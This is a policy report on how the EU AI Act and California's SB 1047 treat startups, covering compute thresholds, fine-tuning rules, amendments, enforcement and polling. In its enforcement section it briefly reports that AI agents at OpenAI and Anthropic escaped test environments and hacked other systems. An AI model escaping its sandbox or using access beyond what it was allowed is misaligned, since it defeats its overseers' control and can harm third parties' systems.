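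At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs about $139,000, which many startups can afford. The Commission describes that amount of compute as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the usual formula of six FLOP per parameter per token, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than Meta used for Llama 3, so many models of that size will fall below it. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount. The Commission had consulted on a lower threshold but dropped it because the additional models it would have covered came from academics and research non-profits.

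### What open-source developers are excused from

The provider of an open-source model doesn't have to write the technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary, because people can learn little about the training data from a model's published parameters.

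Many open-weight models do not count as open-source under the Act because its conditions are strict. The developer must publish the parameters, the architecture and instructions for use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

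The developer also can't charge for the model. The guidelines exclude a developer that gives the model to academics and sells it to businesses, or that offers it only on its own website with advertisements. Selling optional support or a premium version is allowed. Making a published model free for research and charging for commercial use is an obvious way for a startup to earn money, and Mistral did this with Codestral, a coding model it released in May 2024. The exemption suits hobbyists, universities and companies that make their money elsewhere better than startups whose product is the model.

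### Systemic-risk models

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. Such a model loses the open-source exemptions. Its provider must also test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold.

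A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, so staying under the threshold doesn't fully protect a small company with an exceptionally capable model.

The fear was partly right for Mistral. Epoch AI lists it among the developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, so it has the same safety duties as Google. A revenue threshold of $500 million, like those in later American laws, would have exempted Mistral at the time. Supporters of the Act can reply, as supporters of licensing do, that a company that can pay for such a training run can also pay for the tests.

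### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Far more European startups adapt other companies' models than train their own. Under the Act, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much modification this takes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream developer becomes the provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

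Suppose a startup spends about $14,000 to fine-tune a 10^25 FLOP model with 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1% of the original compute. To become the model's provider, it would have to use a third of the original compute, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 333 times as much fine-tuning and would cost about $4.6 million. The company that trained the original model therefore keeps the provider's duties. The startup may still have duties for its product, for example if it sells software that screens job applicants.

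If a startup doesn't know the compute used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

| Original model | One-third line | Cost of reaching it | Share used by 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million | 0.3% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 | $463,000 | 3% |
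| 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 | 30% |
| Unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million | 0.3% |
| Unknown, other | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 | 30% |

The startup in the example is safe in every row, but the last row could catch others. If a model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train but its developer never disclosed the figure, a startup that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would exceed the fallback threshold, despite using less than 1% of the original compute. The startup can avoid this by making a reasonable estimate of the original compute, and the guidelines explain how. It needs to do this only because the original developer didn't disclose the figure.

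A startup that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model is a systemic-risk model, the startup takes on the full safety duties, including notifying the Commission. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach the threshold for becoming a provider, which fits Heim and Koessler's estimates.

A startup can also become a provider without training a model. If a developer outside Europe has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, and a startup builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats the startup as the model's provider.

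Some researchers worry instead that the rule is too generous. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning measurably improves a model's general performance once it reaches about 14% of the original compute, and recommended that the United States count it from 15%. The EU's threshold of one-third is more than twice that. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add 2.9 × 10^24, and exceed 10^25 in total without crossing the one-third threshold. The Commission could still step in, because that threshold is only indicative. Its officials seem to have accepted this gap to leave ordinary fine-tuning alone.

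### How the Commission has presented the rules

The European Commission's message to small companies has been consistent and mostly accurate. When it published the guidelines in July 2025, a spokesperson said that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises that the "vast majority of developers" can build on existing models without excessive regulation.

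The guidelines treat the one-third threshold as an indication that a downstream developer has become a provider, but the FAQ presents it as a rule, saying that this happens "specifically" when the developer passes the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In practice, a startup can probably rely on the guidelines, because the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and has said it will follow them.

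A code of practice, also from July 2025, sets out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. This gives companies without a legal department a strong reason to sign. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed, although Mistral's chief executive had joined other business leaders that month in asking for a two-year pause in the Act.

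The Commission has also promised extra consideration for companies releasing their first systemic-risk model. It runs a service desk for questions about the Act, and small companies get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a product under an authority's supervision before selling it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers conceded in its preamble that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", and blamed delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations (the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)).

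Most of the relief concerns high-risk systems, which are AI products used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026 but now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

The Omnibus also created a category called the small mid-cap. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines it as a company that has outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. These companies now get several benefits previously reserved for smaller ones, including a short documentation form, priority in sandboxes and lower maximum fines. This partly meets the complaint that exemptions punish growth, since a startup no longer loses all these benefits when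 it hires its 250th employee. All small and medium-sized companies may now also use a simplified quality-management system, previously open only to the very smallest, unless they have "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A startup may therefore lose this option if a large corporation owns a big share of it.

None of this changed the duties for general-purpose models. The difference is clearest in the fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine for a small company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with €1 million in turnover, that is €30,000. For breaches of the general-purpose rules, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts, so the same company could in theory be fined €15 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would surely impose far less, but a founder or an investor's lawyer reading the Act will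 still see the €15 million maximum.

### Costs, surveys and the difficulty of reading the rules

The best-known cost figures are forecasts from before the Act passed. In a 2021 study paid for by the Commission, a team led by the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk product. A company that already has one, such as a medical device maker, would spend much less. The estimate does not include the cost of documenting a general-purpose model.

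In 2022 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI, and several national AI associations surveyed 113 European AI startups. A third expected their systems to count as high-risk, about twice the upper end of the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%. Sixteen percent were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. The associations had an interest in the result, startups worried about the Act were probably more likely to answer, and the Act's text changed a good deal afterwards. Still, the gap between the two estimates suggests that many founders could not tell which rules would apply to them.

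The trade group ACT represents small app developers, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that it got more than half of its funding from Apple. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes the Omnibus but objects that a later deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper, and that companies building on general-purpose models got no relief. ACT had asked for templates and practical tools, and says it mostly received changes to the legal text. Compliance is complicated enough that ACT advises members to sort their AI products into five groups, each of which now has its own deadlines.

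EU laws differ in how they define "small". As of June 2026, a law on financial markets was set to define a small mid-cap as a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). A firm with 800 employees would qualify under that law but not under the AI Act.

An exemption saves a company money only if working out that it applies costs less than complying. The startup in the fine-tuning example can do this with one division and perhaps an hour of reading. A startup that publishes its own model, sells a hosted version and has a customer in recruitment probably needs a lawyer. The Commission could remove much of this cost without changing the law, for example by offering an official online test whose result protects anyone who answers honestly.

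### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, test models, order providers to withdraw them, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

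A team of that size can't pursue every startup with a 10^23 FLOP model, and its known targets are large companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the exemption would protect two of the world's largest AI companies as well as university laboratories.

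The Commission may also have questioned a wider group of companies. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, an article on a small news site, that on 1 September it sent questions about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies. If the number is right, some of the letters probably went to companies well below the frontier. Answering a regulator's questions takes up a small company's time even if no fine follows.

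## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over whom it covered

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, according to the list of versions in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

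Wiener said he had always meant to leave startups alone. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz told founders that the bill threatened both them and open-weight models. The wording changed so often that a claim that was right in March could be wrong by July.

### The first definition of a covered model

The bill's duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". In the version that Wiener introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a model could qualify if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", or if it could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance" on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare leading models. A model with similar general capability was not exempt just because it fell short on one benchmark. This version set no minimum training cost and did not exempt small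 companies.

The performance clause had a sensible purpose, since a compute threshold alone would miss a cheap model as dangerous as an expensive one. But the bill measured performance against a model from 2024, so as training methods improved, the clause could also have covered later and much cheaper models. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would then take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. At a constant $2 per chip-hour, the cost of training it would fall from $139 million to about $5 million, an amount that startups can raise.

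In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) noted that the words "in 2024" had remained in the bill by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to delete them. Without the year, the clause could have meant performance similar to any model ever trained with 10^26 FLOP, which cheap models would still have reached in time. It could also have meant performance similar to current models trained with that much compute, a standard that would have risen with the technology and stayed above most startups' models. Developers could not have tested their models against either standard in 2024, because nobody had released a model trained with that much compute.

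Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties and doing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the developer could exclude this possibility, it had to certify that under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour.

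A startup caught by the performance clause could have certified its model more easily if the model scored lower on every relevant benchmark than one a developer had already certified. The startup would still have had to file a sworn certificate and pay any fee the agency charged.

### Startups and the $100 million floor

On 20 May, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that "no garage startups or teenagers tinkering" with open weights would have to do anything under the bill. He acknowledged "good faith concerns" that its current language could burden smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering changes to the definition. He described covered models as costing more than $100 million "today", which was a fair estimate, but the bill did not yet contain that figure.

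Critics of the definition were therefore right until the bill was amended on 5 June. At a town hall soon after the letter, Wiener had promised to make training cost a condition of coverage (Transformer, *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*). The amendment removed the performance clause, and the bill now covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that much computing would have cost more than $100 million at market prices.

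Because of the cost floor, cheaper chips would take models out of the bill's scope rather than bring smaller companies into it. On the earlier assumptions, a 10^26 FLOP run would be exempt once a chip-hour cost less than about $1.44. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), saw this as a possible safety problem. If models of that size turned out to be dangerous, the legislature itself would have to lower the floor.

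Y Combinator published its letter of opposition later in June. More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatories appreciated the amendments but said the bill could still plausibly cover existing software such as Google's search algorithm. This was false, since nobody had released anything trained with 10^26 FLOP. Wiener replied on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), saying the two thresholds limited the bill to "large labs, not startups". He also said, less accurately, that the bill did not use the term "frontier model", although the name of its new agency included it.

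Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August with a letter from its chief legal officer that cited the bill section by section. The firm wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it said that several of its portfolio companies had raised more than that, but the amount a company raises doesn't show how much it spends on one training run.

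The firm also said that at least three existing models, including GPT-4, already exceeded a threshold in the bill. But that threshold, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. None of the three had reached the 10^26 FLOP required for a new model to be covered.

Its argument about fine-tuning was better. Under the July text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP became the developer of a new covered model. On the earlier assumptions, that much computing cost about $42 million, so the rule did not yet threaten small companies. But the cost would fall, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could also have lowered the compute threshold. Because the text set no minimum spending for fine-tuning, Wiener could not promise that the rule would never reach a startup.

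The firm then wrote, wrongly, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Only someone who trained such a model, or fine-tuned one with enough compute, counted as its developer. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accuses the firm of misreading the word "developer". The accusation is fair for this second claim but not for the first, because the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning when the firm wrote.

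Two weeks later, Wiener added a spending threshold for fine-tuning. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a company spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could change that figure. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

### The prison claim

The only crime a developer could commit under the bill was lying in a certification. Y Combinator warned in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). No version of the bill would have jailed developers for that. Under California law, a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true something they know to be false, so an honest but mistaken forecast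 is not perjury. The March version also treated developers who made a good-faith error as compliant if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements.

Other opponents made narrower, accurate claims. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out that developers had to certify under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital association NVCA, listed "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities". The letter was less accurate about the rest of the bill, and in August still quoted a safety test that the Assembly had removed in June.

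Andreessen Horowitz made the most thoughtful version of the argument. An officer would have had to swear to matters of judgement, such as the size of the harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable". The firm predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, making the documents longer and less useful. This is plausible, because companies already write other legal disclosures that way. But after 5 June the problem would have affected only officers at companies training models that cost over $100 million, not founders in general.

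According to Brookings, prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, though some critics worried about an ambitious prosecutor. Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August. Companies would instead have filed statements of compliance, subject to the existing law on giving false documents to a public agency.

### The "kill switch"

The February bill required some developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model, and all its copies and derivatives, on every device in the custody, control or possession "of a person". The bill didn't specify which person. If the drafters meant the developer, a company that published its model's parameters could comply, because it wouldn't have to stop the copies other people had downloaded to their own machines. If they meant anyone, no such company could comply.

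Critics and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis both called the shutdown requirement a kill switch. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, asked how a developer could shut down an open model after strangers had downloaded it. Y Combinator wrote in its letter that the requirement could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development".

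Wiener wrote in May that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. By 5 June the bill counted only the devices of the original developer and of anyone operating a large computing cluster. It also exempted models released under certain licences. The exemption seemed to describe open-source licences without naming them, and the California Chamber of Commerce reasonably complained that it was unnecessarily hard to interpret.

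On 20 June the Assembly replaced the bill's definition of a full shutdown with a simpler one that had a new flaw. A full shutdown now meant stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the limit seemed to protect open-weight developers from having to shut down copies they didn't control. But the second item had no such limit, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that the duty therefore applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li also said the provision would kill open-source AI. Brookings calls several other claims about the bill false but considers this one ambiguous. In August, Wiener added "controlled by a developer" to the second item as well.

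The claim of a ban thus exaggerated a real defect in the drafting. Wiener's intention had been clear since May, but a developer's lawyer has to advise on the bill's text, which didn't fully match that intention until August.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that every developer would need a kill switch because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. This was wrong, because developers can estimate compute and cost in advance, and the bill accepted a developer's own reasonable assessment of the cost at the start of training.

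### Responsibility for other people's changes

The best-founded complaint was that developers were responsible for other people's changes to their models. Under the February text, a developer who found that a model might be dangerous had to take reasonable steps before release to prevent people from causing a catastrophe with it or with a modified version. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A company that modified another's model had hardly any duties. Brookings counts this among the bill's real problems and notes that under the 16 May version, a company could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it.

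Under the amendment of 5 June, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a mere derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original model's training compute. On 20 June the Assembly replaced this percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to a third of the compute used in the smallest covered training run. Its privacy committee doubted that any developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe through so much additional training. It compared leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee estimated that those examples came to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. It kept the limit but allowed the new agency to revise it from 2027.

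The August amendments narrowed developers' responsibility further, making a developer liable for a catastrophe only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be liable if a criminal turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous one just as easily from scratch. The final text's definition of a derivative also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it excludes any copy that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million, though a court could still have asked whether the original model had materially enabled the harm.

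Even under the final bill, the original developer could be liable for some harms that strangers caused with modified copies of its model. Brookings notes that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous one. People can disagree about whether that is unjust, since the developer can't control the copies but did choose to release the model.

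The two sides also disagreed about whether this liability was new. Wiener wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for purely economic loss. That rule would do little to protect a developer after a bioweapon attack, since the victims would have suffered more than economic loss and most would have no contract with the developer.

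In his July letter, Wiener wrongly wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill at that time also let the attorney general seek fines for violations that had harmed nobody. Wiener removed this power in August, after Anthropic asked him to.

### The amendments and "reasonable care"

Wiener announced the last large set of changes on 15 August, and the Assembly amended the bill on 19 and 22 August.

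| Date | Amendment | Complaint it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | $100 million floor for training cost; performance clause removed | The bill would cover cheaper models |
| 5 June | Fine-tuning with over 25% of the original compute no longer produces a derivative | Original developers would answer for unlimited changes |
| 20 June | 25% replaced by 3 × 10^25 FLOP; shutdown duty limited to derivatives the developer controls | Open-weight models would need a kill switch |
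| August | Same limit for the covered model itself | The June wording was ambiguous |
| August | $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Startups that adapt models could become developers |
| August | "Reasonable assurance" changed to "reasonable care" | Developers would have to prove their models safe |
| August | Perjury penalty and Frontier Model Division removed | Founders risked prison; the new agency was excessive |

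The change to "reasonable care" responded to opponents' largely false claim that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called this virtually impossible. When they wrote, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Andreessen Horowitz complained more precisely that the bill barely defined reasonable assurance beyond stating what it was not. Courts have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries, and Brookings expected the new wording to make the law more predictable and probably less strict.

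One successful complaint made the bill stricter. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for an exemption before training it, even though they couldn't test it until it was trained. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that this made little sense and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The committee also made outside audits compulsory.

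### Why the opposition continued

Most of the amendments protected small companies. Meta was a large company whose Llama models were approaching the compute threshold, so it could expect the bill to cover it despite those protections. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Meta's warning that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and a similar warning from Google. Meta published open-weight models, so it also had more reason than Google to fear liability for changes other people made to them.

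Startups that used Meta's models could share this concern even if the bill did not cover them. The AI Alliance reported that developers had uploaded more than 600 models derived from Llama 3, and argued that compliance costs might discourage large companies from publishing their models. In a later statement on the possible veto, it said its concerns remained. A cost floor does not answer this argument, but the argument rests on a prediction about what Meta would have done, and Meta had a strong interest in making the threat sound credible.

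Investors had other reasons to keep opposing the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies and hoped that some would grow enough to spend more than $100 million on training. Many opponents also rejected the bill's whole approach. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a group from across the political spectrum accepted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but said that no amendment could fix a bill that regulated model development.

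For its public campaign against the bill, Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter to legislators and a claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Fortune (2024) reported that the critics included large technology companies, venture capitalists, startups and open-source organisations, along with Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

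Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August, the day Wiener announced his amendments. In the letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they called it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do", although the bill had never required complete control. Four days later, two of the signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly. In that letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, they argued that the bill would push developers of highly capable systems to keep their models closed.

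Lofgren also believed Congress should handle the issue, a view she repeated in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). This exasperated the bill's sponsors. In *Setting the Record Straight*, an open reply from the youth group Encode Justice, Gandhi asked why members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" over AI were obstructing a state that was ready to act.

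### Newsom's veto

Y Combinator lobbied against the bill until the end. Luther Lowe, its advocate in Washington, held an event about the bill and urged the incubator's head, Garry Tan, to ask Newsom for a veto, which Tan did on 26 September. Lowe later said, "I like to think we had a big impact" (BNN Bloomberg, *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe*, 2024). In explaining his veto, Newsom did repeat some concerns from the event, such as the bill's lack of flexibility.

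In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only "the most expensive and large-scale models", which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He never suggested that it covered small developers, which was the startups' main complaint. He also faulted the bill for ignoring how people use AI, since it would apply strict standards to a large model performing basic functions but none to a smaller one making critical decisions with sensitive data.

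Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53. But a law based on his reasons for the 2024 veto would regulate smaller models or particular uses of AI, and either approach would affect far more small companies than SB 1047 would have.

In his veto message, Newsom also overlooked how the bill had come to focus so narrowly on expensive models. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have updated the compute threshold, which partly met his call for adaptability, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor. Wiener had added that floor to reassure startups. In the same amendment, he had dropped the performance clause, which would not have covered specialised models but could have covered a cheap general-purpose model as capable as the large ones.

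## What polls on SB 1047 show about the startup argument

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both promoted polls on the bill. Nearly all found large majorities in favour. The exception, a survey that described the bill as a threat to small startups, found more opposition than support.

### How three polls described the bill

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for oversight of AI, polled 1,000 Californians online on 9 July. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the wording. Respondents first read that the bill would require companies developing advanced AI to run safety tests, and would make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. They then read a case for the bill, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a case against it, about red tape and companies leaving California. Just before answering, they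 read the opponents' worry that such laws "will hit small AI developers and open source developers hardest".

The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that 59% of respondents supported the bill, 20% opposed it and the rest were unsure. Among respondents who worked in tech, 64% supported it and 17% opposed it, though a sample of 1,000 can't have included many of them.

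A month later the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters, also online. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the full question, which described SB 1047 as a law that would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The question then stated as fact that "small startup companies" might be fined tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought companies would leave the state. It gave no argument for the bill and did not mention safety. Respondents had read, just before this question, an estimate that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. This time 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

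The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and promoted the poll, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. The bill did contain fines, but Bold Decision added the reference to small startups. By then only the fine-tuning rule could conceivably have applied to a small startup, and even then the size of the fine makes the claim hard to defend. First fines were capped at 10% of a model's development cost, so a company would have had to spend $200 million on a model to risk a $20 million fine.

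Critics also complained about the AI Policy Institute's wording, so in September the institute wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who opposed the bill and later co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* quotes the main question, which mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. This time the question gave the opponents' case first. They argued that the bill could centralise power in the industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition. The poll found that 62% of voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

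| Poll (2024) | Sample | Case for the bill | How small developers came up | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Given | As a worry of opponents | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | None | As a fact | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute and Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Given | Indirectly, through open-source AI and competition | 62% | 25% |

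### What explains the difference

Timing doesn't explain the difference between the polls. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* reports 65% support and 25% opposition in another poll, taken on 4 and 5 August, days before Bold Decision's. Support was 37 percentage points higher than in Bold Decision's poll, and the two polls' combined margin of error is about 6 points. Wiener announced his last large set of amendments on 15 August, after both polls had ended.

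The samples don't explain it either. Bold Decision and the joint September poll both questioned only likely voters. About a quarter of respondents or slightly fewer chose "neutral" in the Bold Decision poll and "not sure" in the July poll.

A sponsor mostly affects a poll by choosing the questions and deciding whether to publish the answers, and both sides of the SB 1047 debate had an interest in the results. In The Guardian in October 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely, who was sympathetic to the bill, counted six statewide polls that included arguments for and against it. All six found strong majorities in favour, but groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all of them. The joint poll is the best evidence against sponsor bias, because an opponent helped to write it and it found about the same majority.

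The remaining explanation is the wording of the questions. A one-sided question can apparently turn majority support for a bill into a plurality against it. When respondents read the worry about small developers alongside the case for the bill, most still supported it, even though the July question left out the $100 million threshold, Wiener's main reply to the startups.

However, the polls can't show how much of the reversal came from the startup claim, because nobody randomly assigned respondents to one wording or the other. Bold Decision's question also mentioned bureaucrats, a powerful agency and departing companies, and left out the bill's purpose. Any of these could have reduced support for the bill. The July poll gave the agency a friendlier description, as a new division to oversee compliance with safety requirements, and 53% supported it while 13% opposed it.

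A poll question can also change people's answers by describing a different bill, without persuading them about the real one. A person could consistently favour safety tests for Google and oppose a law that fines small startups for disobeying officials. Wiener made this point when he told The American Prospect that Bold Decision's question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". He also called it a push poll, which isn't quite right, because a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey, and Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and reported the answers. But the result is weak evidence of how voters would weigh the startup argument if they knew whom the bill covered.

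The balanced polls have weaknesses of their own. In the July question, opponents accused supporters of fear mongering, which may have put some respondents off. Respondents also read each argument only once, in a sentence or two, whereas in a real campaign one side may repeat its message for months while the other can barely afford to reply.

### The item that named startups

Later in the joint poll, respondents read who was on each side. The supporters included most of the state legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large union. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, San Francisco mayor London Breed, and many AI startups and investors. The critics warned that the bill's vague language and extensive requirements could disproportionately burden startups and smaller companies. Forty-eight percent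 of respondents agreed more with the supporters and 33% with the critics.

The bill's side therefore led by 15 points here, compared with 37 on the main question. The figures by party suggest that the names in the question, rather than the startup argument, may explain the difference. In a separate item, the AI Policy Institute had asked which side's arguments people agreed with, without listing names, and the supporters led by 54% to 28%. Between that item and the one with names, the share siding with supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but hardly moved among Republicans (46% and 47%). This would fit with voters following familiar names, since Pelosi and Breed are Democrats and Musk had endorsed Donald Trump that summer. The arguments also differed between the two items, so the poll can't separate their effect from that of the names.

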